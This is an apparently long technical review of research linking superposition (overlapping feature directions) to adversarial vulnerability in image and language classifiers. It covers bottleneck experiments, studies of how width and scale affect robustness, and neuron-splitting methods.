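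The best attack depends only on dot products, so rotating all the directions together leaves it unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues prove this as a separate proposition and use it to explain why one attack can work on several networks. The result also means that polysemantic neurons make no difference here, because a rotation can make every neuron polysemantic without helping the attacker.

### Attacks found by search

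Attackers normally search for a harmful change by gradient descent instead of deriving it. Stevinson and colleagues compared the changes found this way with those given by the formula, using cosine similarity, the dot product of two changes after scaling both to length 1. The average similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random changes of the same length scored about 0.

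This match follows partly from algebra. In a linear network, each step of the search is a weighted mix of the best attacks towards all the rival classes, so once one rival dominates, the step follows the formula for that rival. Shi and colleagues also point out that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability. It describes the best attack on any network of this kind, including one whose class directions do not overlap.

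The stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed the overlap. When the width equalled the number of classes, the networks learned class directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any strength tested. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the true class. In this task, attacks can succeed only through interference, because without overlap each score tracks the total for its class, so changing the network's answer requires changing which total is largest, and that changes the true class too.

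The 2025 version also kept the width at 2 and varied the number of classes. Under one moderate attack, robust accuracy was 100% with two classes, 88% with four, 75% with six and 56% with eight, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed above 99%. Since the width was fixed, the decline came from crowding more classes into the same two dimensions. In another test, the experimenters forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not alter its inputs, as the formula predicts.

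An independent replication of these small-classifier experiments also found that robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes per dimension rose. With a more thorough search, it found robust accuracy of 97.3% for five classes in five dimensions, slightly short of a perfect defence.

### Why an attack on one network works on another

Attackers often cannot inspect the network they want to fool, so they develop an attack on their own network and hope it transfers to the target. If attacks exploit a particular arrangement of overlapping directions, they should transfer only between networks with similar arrangements.

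Stevinson and colleagues tested this with 7 classes in 2 dimensions by changing which classes tended to be active together. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes were active in pairs, training put the two classes in each pair at right angles, which reduces interference between them, but did not fix the rest of the arrangement, and 33% of attacks transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, the arrangement was nearly fixed, and 98% of attacks transferred.

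All these networks had the same number of classes per dimension, so the amount of crowding does not determine which attack works. An attacker needs to know how the directions are arranged, and can infer much of that from the statistics of the training data.

### From 2 to 10 dimensions

For real images, Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and process them with the same design as a language model. Before the final scores, they inserted a bottleneck made of two linear maps, one from the network's 384 output dimensions down to m and another from m to the classes. They trained some networks on CIFAR-10 and others on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The networks had one direction per class, so d is 10 or 100.

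| Dataset | Width (m) | Mean overlap | Correlation between attack and overlap | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 67.9% |
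| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 70.2% |

Mean overlap is the average absolute cosine between two class directions. It is smaller for CIFAR-100 because each class can spread its overlap over 99 others. When the width is a fifth of the number of classes, the smallest possible total squared overlap per class is 4 in both datasets.

Geometry accounts for the mean overlap at both ends of the CIFAR-10 range. Ten directions spaced evenly around a circle have a mean overlap of 0.61, the value measured at width 2. At width 10, the directions could all be at right angles, but classification doesn't require this, because only the differences between the classifier's scores matter. Ten directions spread as far apart as possible, with the same angle between every pair, have pairwise cosines of −1/9 and therefore a mean overlap of 0.11, close to the measured value of 0.12.

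The remaining overlap at width 10 is therefore probably harmless. If every other class j overlaps as much with s as with t, then wⱼ · wₜ − wⱼ · wₛ is zero, and moving from s towards t does not change the score of class j.

The correlation in the table measures how closely the effects of real attacks match those predicted from the overlap between class directions. For each successful attack, Stevinson and colleagues calculated how strongly the change to the image pushed each class's score up or down, and compared this with the prediction. They left out the original class and the new one because any successful attack must affect those two scores in the expected way. In one attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car, the change also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted.

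Some of this correlation would appear in a narrow bottleneck whatever the attack exploited, because two dimensions offer few ways to move from one class to another. A push in a random direction that favours the new class over the old one would have an average correlation of roughly 0.6 with the prediction. The 0.89 at width 2 is well above that, but part of the decline with width comes from having more directions available. At width 10, the predicted pushes on the other classes are also close to zero. This leaves little for an attack to correlate with, so a low correlation does not mean that attacks fail.

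Networks trained from different random starting weights arranged the classes similarly, with cats close to dogs, for example. Stevinson and colleagues attribute this to classes that are hard for the network to distinguish. When they started from a network already trained on millions of other images, accuracy was near 100% and the classes were about equally spaced, in an order that varied from run to run.

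### Accuracy under attack

An appendix to the 2026 version gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at each width. The attacker could change every colour value by at most 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. For comparison, Stevinson and colleagues tested the networks on images with 15 kinds of ordinary damage, such as blur, noise and bad weather. The last column divides accuracy under attack by accuracy on unaltered images, which gives the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack.

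| Width (m) | Ordinary images | Damaged images | Attacked images | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 15% |

Shi and colleagues fairly describe the robust accuracy as low and approximately flat. It rose by 2.3 percentage points while mean overlap fell by four fifths. That rise is larger than the variation between training runs, but accuracy on ordinary images rose by more than 31 points over the same range. The attack succeeded on a slightly larger share of correctly classified images at width 10 than at width 2.

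Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to rule out another explanation, that narrow networks are fragile because they have less capacity. Accuracy on damaged images followed accuracy on ordinary ones, but accuracy under attack did not, so attacks are not just another kind of damage that weaker networks handle badly. The same figures are also evidence against interference in the last layer being the main cause of these networks' vulnerability. If it were, removing most of the overlap should have protected many more images from attack.

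Two explanations could reconcile the result with the small classifier, where removing the overlap stopped every attack. First, attacks may exploit weaknesses other than superposition. Stevinson and colleagues write that attacks exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and that superposition may matter most where capacity is limited. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. Second, the interference may be in earlier layers. Widening the bottleneck makes room for ten class directions, but the layers before it keep the same width and may have to carry far more than ten features. Measuring overlap there would require finding those features first.

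### A different result with the earlier layers frozen

The 2025 version's results are more favourable. For that experiment, Stevinson and colleagues trained a vision transformer without a bottleneck, froze its weights and then trained only an added bottleneck. The table shows each network's accuracy under attack as a share of its accuracy on ordinary images.

| Largest change to any input value | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
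|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 96.0% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| 0.01 | 61.7% | 69.6% | 77.0% | 81.8% |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 6.7% | 9.3% | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The wider bottlenecks did better, and the difference was largest for attacks of medium strength. Width doesn't change the outcome when an attack is so weak that it always fails or so strong that it always succeeds. The 2026 table covers only one attack strength, which turned at least 80% of correct answers into wrong ones, so it may have missed a benefit that would appear under a weaker attack.

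Freezing the earlier layers also isolates the last layer better. In the 2026 experiment, the whole network trained with its bottleneck, so the earlier layers could differ between widths too.

The 2025 search used steps of 0.01, as large as the entire change permitted in the second row, so it may have been too coarse to find some attacks that would have worked. Dividing by ordinary accuracy also does not make the networks fully comparable, because a network that gets many images wrong is likely to get others right by only a small margin, which makes those images easier to attack. The higher survival rates could therefore come from wider margins as well as from less interference.

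### Separating overlap from accuracy

The narrowest vision transformers have low accuracy, which complicates every comparison with the wider ones. But two dimensions are enough to separate ten classes. Stevinson and colleagues reached 94.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at width 2 and 97.2% at width 10 with ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. Mean overlap still fell from 0.60 to 0.12, and the correlation between attack and overlap fell from 0.80 to 0.33. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed at about 83% at every width, while overlap fell from 0.16 to 0.05 and the correlation from 0.38 to 0.15.

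A third type of network, MLP-Mixer, had almost the same overlaps on CIFAR-10 as the other two at every width. The overlap evidently depends much more on the number of classes and the width than on the type of network.

The ResNet-50 results show that poor accuracy does not cause the changes in overlap and in the pattern of attacks. However, Stevinson and colleagues do not report robust accuracy for these networks, so it is unclear whether reducing overlap at constant accuracy makes a classifier more robust.

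Other researchers can now run a similar test without training new networks. Second Look Research's *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability* is a public collection of 80 vision transformers, trained from scratch for an independent replication of the image experiments. The models' accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images rose from 54.0% at width 2 to 89.9% at width 10, close to the original figures.

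Twenty of the networks also went through adversarial training. At width 2, their accuracy on ordinary images was 78.4%, compared with 54.0% for ordinary training. This is unusual because adversarial training normally lowers accuracy somewhat. Second Look Research suggests that adversarial training keeps the narrow network from training badly, but treats this as an observation rather than an established result. At widths 3, 5 and 10, the adversarially trained networks all scored between 85% and 86%, so comparing their robust accuracy would come close to testing the effect of overlap alone.

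### When added width goes unused

A layer can also be short of dimensions when it has plenty of neurons. Stevinson and colleagues removed the bottleneck from their vision transformer, leaving 384 dimensions for 10 classes, and trained it on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay. They then used principal component analysis to estimate the layer's effective dimension, the number of dimensions it uses in practice. This method finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. They counted how many of these directions were needed to cover 95% of the total variance.

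| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 29 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Correlation between attack and overlap | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

With the strongest weight decay, attacks again followed the overlap between classes, almost as closely as with a bottleneck of width 3. The network still had 384 dimensions but hardly used most of them. If ten class directions all lie within six dimensions, their squared overlap is at least 10/6 − 1 = 0.67 per class. Adding neurons would not reduce this overlap unless training also spread the classes over more dimensions.

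Ten directions need nine dimensions to be equally far apart, so the classes should start interfering unevenly once fewer than nine are available. The correlation had already jumped by the time the effective dimension reached nine, and at eight it was higher than with an actual bottleneck of width five. An effective dimension of eight is therefore not equivalent to a width of eight, possibly because the count gives equal weight to every direction it includes, even if a few carry most of the variation.

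The count can also miss dimensions that the network uses. Suppose a layer has nine directions with a variance of 1 each, and 40 more that each hold a feature whose value is 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each of those 40 features has a variance of about 0.01, so the first nine directions cover almost 96% of the total variance. The effective dimension would be 9, although the layer uses 49 dimensions and none of its features overlap.

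Stevinson and colleagues suggest that standard weight decay may make networks more vulnerable without anyone intending it. In their experiment, weight decay changed the pattern of successful attacks, but they do not report robust accuracy at each level of decay.

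## Whether wider networks resist attack better

If interference makes networks vulnerable and width reduces interference, wider networks should be harder to fool. The bottleneck experiments tested this in a single layer. Researchers have also compared whole networks of different sizes, usually to learn how to build robust ones, but very few measured feature overlap.

### Correct answers and stable answers

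Early work on adversarial training found that wider networks reached higher robust accuracy, and many researchers came to assume that the method needs width. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined where the gain comes from. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and keeps that answer under attack, so they measured ordinary accuracy and perturbation stability separately. Perturbation stability is the share of all images on which an attack does not change the answer.

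They trained 34-layer WideResNets, image classifiers with adjustable width, on CIFAR-10. The training loss had two parts:

loss = error on ordinary images + λ × penalty for changes under attack

The number λ sets how strongly this regularization pushes the network to keep its outputs steady. The attacker could change every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, four times the limit in the CIFAR-10 bottleneck experiment. The table gives results for three widths, first with the usual λ of 6 and then with the λ that worked best at each width. The last column is robust accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy.

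| Widening factor | λ | Ordinary accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 63% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 64% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 64% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% | 65% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% | 68% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% | 69% |

With λ fixed at 6, wider networks were more accurate but less stable, and the widest did no better under attack than the one half as wide. Researchers had often tuned λ on small networks and reused it on large ones, which hid some of the benefit of width. With the best λ for each width, accuracy under attack rose steadily with width, while stability stayed at 72%.

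Although stability declined with width at λ = 6, the share of correctly classified images that survived the attack did not. Stability also counts wrong answers that stay the same under attack, as about nine in ten of the narrowest network's did. A wider network makes fewer mistakes, so it has fewer of these stable wrong answers. When Wu and colleagues used the original form of adversarial training at its standard setting, the share of correctly classified images that survived fell from 62% to 59%. Width therefore changed this share by only a few points, and the direction depended on the training method.

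Wu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how sensitive a very wide network's loss can be to small changes in the input. The limit grows as √m, where m is the network's width. They then estimated the actual sensitivity during training and found that it was generally higher in wider networks, which the upper limit alone does not show.

### Which layers to widen

A WideResNet processes an image in three successive stages. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed the width of one stage at a time and trained every network adversarially. Narrowing either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy. Narrowing the last stage from a width factor of 10 to 4 raised robust accuracy from about 52% to about 55%, although it removed more than half of the network's parameters. Narrowing it further, to a factor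 of 2, lowered robust accuracy again.

This result counts against a simple version of the interference account, in which removing dimensions always increases crowding. But the narrower stage may also have carried fewer features. In the experiments on feature counts, adversarial training tended to reduce the number of features in narrow networks and increase it in wide ones. Huang and colleagues instead attribute the gain to lower sensitivity. Lower sensitivity alone cannot explain the gain, because narrowing the second stage also lowered the whole network's sensitivity without making it more robust.

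They then kept the improved proportions and scaled all three stages together. Making the network eight times wider increased its parameters from 1 million to 68 million, its robust accuracy from 50.9% to 55.4%, and its ordinary accuracy from 80.6% to 88.1%. The share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack was 63% for both the narrowest and widest networks, and never above 64% for the widths in between. The wider networks resisted more attacks only because they classified more images correctly to begin with.

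Training data made a larger difference. Under a stronger set of attacks, a network of nearly the same size reached 61.0% accuracy when trained with 500,000 additional images and a method designed to use them, compared with 49.2% to 51.8% for the three methods that Huang and colleagues tested without extra data.

### Larger image classifiers and more data

Later studies scaled up networks and data together. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They fitted formulas that predict the loss from the network's size and the amount and quality of the data. They used these formulas to guide the training of a larger network on 500 million samples, which reached a robust accuracy of 73.7%,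 about 3 points above the previous record.

Their results do not single out width. They trained a network with half the widening factor of an earlier record holder, slightly more layers and less than a third of the parameters, using roughly the same training compute. It scored about 1 point higher because its smaller size left compute for more training data. When the synthetic images were good enough, the best use of additional compute was to increase network size and data at about the same rate.

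The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however large the network, partly because the attacks make some test images invalid. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. By their criteria, 727 of these images no longer clearly showed the original object, or even showed a different one. If people also classified the remaining images as well as the network did, their accuracy would be about 90%. Reaching that level by scaling alone would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues consider impractical. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) had also found that larger adversarially trained networks did not become more robust in proportion to their size.

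*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a clearer benefit of size. Across a range of image models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an attack success rate about 13 percentage points lower. However, this average includes random changes, masks placed over the image and ordinary corruptions, none of which were optimised against the particular network. In the bottleneck experiments, accuracy on damaged images rose with ordinary accuracy while accuracy under attack hardly changed, so a trend for damaged images need not hold for optimised attacks.

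### Language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). Most tests were classification tasks, such as recognising spam, in which the attacker added a short piece of text to the input. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model had been right beforehand, which removes the most direct effect of ordinary accuracy on the results.

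Without adversarial training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Pythia models of every size classified at least 98% of ordinary spam examples correctly, so differences in accuracy do not explain the reversal. Size made no difference on a task that compares the lengths of two words.

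Adversarial training made models of every size much more robust, and larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given level of robustness. Each example took more compute, though, and larger models used more compute in total. Larger models that started out more robust stayed more robust, but their advantage did not grow. Larger models also resisted attacks better than smaller ones when the attacker's text appeared shortly before the end of the input, rather than at the very end as in training. No model reliably resisted attacks when the text came at the beginning.

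Defending a larger model takes more compute in absolute terms but can take less relative to its original training. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data and calculated the compute needed to bring the attack success rate on spam down to 10%. This compute grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much compute for its defence, but ten times as much for its original training.

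This exponent is probably too low. Howe and colleagues gave small models up to 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest only 5. The attacks grew stronger over the rounds, so the small models spent longer on weak attacks, which may have inflated the training compute they seemed to need. Among the four smallest models, which shared a schedule, Canale estimated an exponent of 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87. The exponent also applies to only one kind of defence. After training against a weaker attack, no model reached the 10% target against the stronger one.

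### What else changes with width

In both language-model families, larger models are generally deeper as well as wider, so these results concern size more than width. Even a comparison that varied only width would be hard to interpret, because widening a network changes more than how much its features overlap.

The simplest complication is that networks also differ in ordinary accuracy, and the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about which is more robust. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) includes an experiment with neural networks on artificial data, where the true label of every altered input is known. As the networks became more overparameterized, meaning larger relative to what the task required, their error under attack rose by the standard measure but fell when the measure counted only attacks that left the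 true label unchanged. The larger networks were easier to push across a decision boundary with such attacks, but they made so many fewer ordinary mistakes that their total error still fell.

A wider network can also learn more features, and these can make it vulnerable to attack even if none of them overlap. Suppose a classifier adds up ten cues, each read from its own group of pixels. Each cue contributes 1 to the score of the correct class, and an attacker who slightly changes every pixel can reduce each contribution by 0.5. The total falls from 10 to 5, and the classifier still answers correctly. A wider network might learn 20 more cues that contribute only 0.1 each but are just as easy to alter, with all 30 cues at right angles to one another. The total rises to 12, which helps on ordinary images with some noise, but the attacker can now reduce it by 15, to −3, and reverse the answer.

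Width can also change how strongly the output responds to the input, and in theory the effect could go in either direction. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that, for a broad class of data, a network needs more parameters to fit its training examples smoothly than merely to fit them, by a factor equal to the number of input dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so taken literally the factor would be about 3,000. Larger networks could therefore be more robust for a reason unrelated to interference, although the theorem shows only that size is necessary, not that training a large network will produce a smooth function.

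Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, proved that width reduces average robustness when a network has too few parameters for its data and improves it when the network has more than enough. Average robustness is a weaker requirement than resistance to the worst attack. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) shows that training matters even at unlimited width, using an idealised model of extremely wide networks that predict numerical values. If training stops early enough, the networks' error under attack shrinks with more data at the best possible rate. If they go on to fit every training example exactly, while minimising a standard measure of the function's size, the error grows without limit.

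A rise in robust accuracy with width could come from better ordinary accuracy or a smoother function rather than from less interference. A flat or falling trend would not refute the interference account either, because the wider network might have filled its new dimensions with more features, left them unused as in the weight-decay experiment, or still had far too few. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 possible pieces of text using 4,096 dimensions. If each piece had its own direction of length 1, a direction's squared overlaps with all the others would add up to at least about 30 on average. Doubling the width would lower that minimum only to about 15.

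### Changing the overlap at a fixed width

To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the overlap between features while keeping the width, the number of parameters and the set of features the same. One could train pairs of identical networks on the same task, with a loss term that pushes feature directions apart in one network and lets them overlap in the other. On unaltered inputs, the two networks would need equal accuracy and similar margins between the scores of competing classes. If the network with less overlap then kept more of its correct answers across a range of attack strengths, interference would probably explain the difference.

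A second comparison would widen the network and add features in proportion, keeping d/m constant. Interference should then change little, so any large change in robustness would have to come from some other effect of width.

Both comparisons are feasible in artificial tasks, but in a trained image or language model, a penalty on estimated feature directions might move the overlap to features the estimate missed. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* proposes a less direct test: limiting superposition through the network's design and then measuring robustness. It describes the causal link between superposition and robustness as not yet established.

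## Splitting neurons without adding parameters

Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020) separated the effect of width from that of extra weights in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* They widened networks but fixed a random set of weights at zero, so that the number of remaining weights stayed the same. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 with 64 channels in its first layer and 11.7 million weights reached 68.0% accuracy. Widening it to 181 channels raised accuracy to 70.9% with 90.7 million weights, and to 70.7% with the original 11.7 million, so most of the improvement came from width. At 256 channels, the network limited to 11.7 million weights did slightly worse than at 181, while the one without that limit reached 71.9%.

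Golubeva and colleagues proposed that wide, sparse networks do better because they start out more like an infinitely wide network, but they did not measure interference. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* and measured how much features overlap before and after the widening.

### How to split a neuron

The procedure, which Kong and colleagues call fixed parameter expansion, has five steps:

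1. Train an ordinary network for 25 passes through the data, until it has almost stopped improving.
2. Replace each neuron in the hidden layer with α copies, where α is 2 or 4.
3. Divide the neuron's input weights among its copies, so that each input feeds exactly one of them.
4. Give every copy the neuron's bias and output weights. This adds output weights, so remove the smallest weights in both layers until the total is back to the original number.
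5. Train for another 25 passes, keeping the removed connections at zero. The unsplit network gets 25 more passes too.

For example, a network with 32 inputs, 8 neurons and one output has 256 input weights and 8 output weights. Splitting each neuron in two gives 16 neurons with 16 inputs each, which keeps the 256 input weights but doubles the output weights to 16, so eight weights must be pruned. A much larger share of the weights must be pruned when a network has many outputs. With 512 inputs, 8 neurons and 100 classes, splitting each neuron in four raises the number of weights from 4,896 to 7,296, so the final pruning step removes about a third of them.

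Splitting also changes what the network computes. Each copy has its own ReLU, so negative input from one group of inputs can no longer cancel positive input from another. Suppose a neuron with no bias receives +3 from one group and −1 from another. It outputs ReLU(2) = 2. If each group feeds its own copy, the copies output 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

Neurons can also be split without changing the network's function. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) groups the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly by which neurons in the previous layer were responsible. It then divides the neuron's incoming weights among subunits, one per group, and adds the subunits' outputs together before the activation function. In the image model DINOv2, a similarity score for the images that most activate each unit rose from 36 to 65, while classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Since the split network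 gives the same output as the original for every input, any attack that fools the original also fools the split one. Making units less polysemantic therefore need not affect accuracy or robustness. Any gain in accuracy from fixed parameter expansion has to come from the separate ReLUs and the further training.

### How many collisions splitting removes

Kong and colleagues estimated the effect of splitting for an artificial task. The network receives inputs that are each on or off, divided into clauses of k inputs, and must output yes if every input in at least one clause is on. Each clause counts as a feature. A neuron "covers" a clause if it connects to all k of the clause's inputs, and two clauses collide on a neuron that covers both.

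In the unsplit network, every neuron has a connection to every input, so every pair of clauses collides on every neuron. After splitting, each copy receives a share 1/α of the inputs. If the shares are random, the chance that one copy receives all 2k inputs of two particular clauses is about (1/α)²ᵏ. There are α times as many neurons, so the number of collisions changes by a factor of about

α × α⁻²ᵏ = α^−(2k−1)

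With two copies and four inputs per clause, this factor is 2⁻⁷ = 1/128. With four copies it is about 1/16,000. The approximation assumes many inputs. For eight clauses, which have only 32 inputs, the exact factor for two copies is about 1/400.

The same sparsity makes it harder to cover even one clause. By Kong and colleagues' formula, a network split in two needs about 41 original neurons to have a 95% chance of covering all eight clauses. With eight original neurons, each clause has about a 43% chance of having no neuron that covers it after a random split, so on average three or four of the eight clauses are uncovered. A network can still partly detect an uncovered clause by combining neurons that each receive some of its inputs.

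### Eight clauses and eight neurons

Kong and colleagues trained a network with eight neurons on eight clauses of four inputs each. The answer was yes for half of the examples, so guessing would score 50%. For this illustration, they trained the network for 1,000 passes, split each neuron in two, and trained for another 1,000 passes. They split the neurons either at random or by clause, with all four inputs of a clause going to the same copy.

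| Network | Neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsplit | 8 | 78.7% |
| Random split | 16 | 88.7% |
| Split by clause | 16 | 99.4% |

In the unsplit network, the weights showed a clear pattern for only four of the eight clauses. In this pattern, a neuron has four positive input weights, a negative bias and a positive output weight, so it responds only if all four inputs are on. After the split by clause, the pattern was clear for all eight.

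Splitting by clause probably worked better than splitting at random because it guarantees that every clause reaches some neurons in full. The number of collisions does not explain the difference. Splitting by clause gives each copy four complete clauses, which can form six pairs, so the 16 copies have 96 possible collisions, compared with 224 in the unsplit network. A random split leaves about half a collision on average in the whole network, yet it was less accurate.

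A shortage of neurons does not explain the unsplit network's errors either. Each input is between 3 and 3.5 when on and between 0 and 0.5 when off, so the four inputs of a clause add up to at least 12 if all are on and at most 11 otherwise. A neuron that adds them up with a bias of −11 responds exactly when its clause is true, and eight such neurons solve the whole task with 40 of the 264 available weights. Training did not find this solution. Kong and colleagues suggest that a neuron connected to several clauses receives conflicting corrections during training, which makes it hard for it to learn any one clause cleanly. In this example, splitting seems to have helped by making a good solution easier to find. In a separate experiment on images, splitting the network earlier in training led to better final accuracy, which fits the same explanation.

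### Capacity and similarity

To measure overlap, Kong and colleagues added up the feature capacities of all the clauses, the shares of a dimension that they have to themselves. They also computed the average cosine similarity between the weights of different neurons. These are averages over five networks that had eight neurons before the split:

| Clauses | Measure | Unsplit | Random split | Split by clause |
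|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Total capacity | 3.9 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| 8 | Cosine similarity | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 20 | Total capacity | 5.8 | 12.0 | 13.1 |
| 20 | Cosine similarity | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 32 | Total capacity | 7.7 | 13.8 | 16.9 |
| 32 | Cosine similarity | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

With eight clauses, the unsplit network used only about half of its eight dimensions of capacity, which again suggests that training rather than width was the obstacle. Splitting raised the average capacity per clause from 0.49 to about 0.87. With 32 clauses, the unsplit network's total capacity was close to its maximum of 8, so the layer was short of dimensions. Splitting by clause raised the total to 16.9, which is more than 16 neurons could hold, so each neuron must have had four copies. The average clause still had only about half a dimension to itself.

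The cosine similarities are weaker evidence, because splitting itself causes part of the decline. Two copies of the same neuron share no inputs, so their similarity is zero. If two different neurons have a similarity of c, and each copy keeps a random share 1/α of the inputs, the similarity between their copies averages about c/α before any further training. The measure also compares neurons, whereas interference depends on the overlap between features.

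When Kong and colleagues varied the number of neurons with the number of clauses fixed at eight, the networks whose capacity rose most also gained most in accuracy. But random splits were consistently less accurate than splits by clause, even though their capacity and similarity were almost the same. A total for the whole layer can fail to show whether the network has everything it needs to detect each feature.

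The benefit was largest when many clauses had to share few neurons. With eight neurons, the relative gain grew with the number of clauses up to about 16 and then levelled off.

### Image classifiers

Kong and colleagues then split the hidden layer of small image classifiers. For FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, the classifier received the pictures directly. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it received 512 numbers describing each image from CLIP, a pretrained OpenAI network whose weights stayed fixed. The table gives accuracy before and after random splits.

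| Task | Neurons before splitting | Unsplit | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 3 | 63.5% | 79.8% |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 85.2% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 57.8% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 128 | 79.2% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 3 | 38.5% | 60.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 16 | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 6 | 13.0% | 13.9% |
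| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 16 | 46.9% | 47.0% |

The gain shrank quickly as the original layer became wider, which is expected from the minimum overlap between class directions. If 100 classes share 4 neurons, the least possible squared overlap per class is 100/4 − 1 = 24, and doubling the number of neurons lowers it to 11.5. With 128 neurons, the minimum is already zero, so extra neurons can help little. The five-layer network for 1,000 classes is an exception, since it gained only about a point even with 6 neurons per layer.

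The real features of photographs are unknown, so Kong and colleagues tried to use the trained weights to find groups of related inputs and keep each group together. With CLIP's descriptions, this did no better than a random split. Either the method failed to find the features or their exact assignment matters less here than in the clause task.

Some of the largest gains from splitting came where the unsplit network had failed to train. In one experiment, the classifier was trained together with a convolutional network that read the CIFAR-100 images directly. With a 256-number description of each image and four neurons, the unsplit classifier's accuracy was 1.0%, the same as guessing among 100 classes, and a random split raised it to 27.0%. That gain provides little evidence about interference, because the unsplit network had learned nothing. With 16 neurons, both versions trained properly,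 and splitting raised accuracy from 48.0% to 50.9%.

On CIFAR-100 with CLIP, splitting each of 32 neurons into four gave about the same accuracy as an ordinary network with 1.2 times as many weights, so the 128 sparse neurons matched about 38 dense ones. An ordinary network with 64 neurons, and therefore twice the weights, was more accurate, at 78.6%. Extra neurons were a poor substitute for extra weights here, unlike in Golubeva and colleagues' ImageNet result.

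### When the number of classes also grows

If splitting helps by relieving a shortage of neurons, it should still help wider networks when they also have more to represent. Kong and colleagues tested this by training on 40, 60, 80 or all 100 of the CIFAR-100 classes. The table shows how many percentage points random splitting added.

| Neurons before splitting | 40 classes | 60 classes | 80 classes | 100 classes |
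|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 15 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
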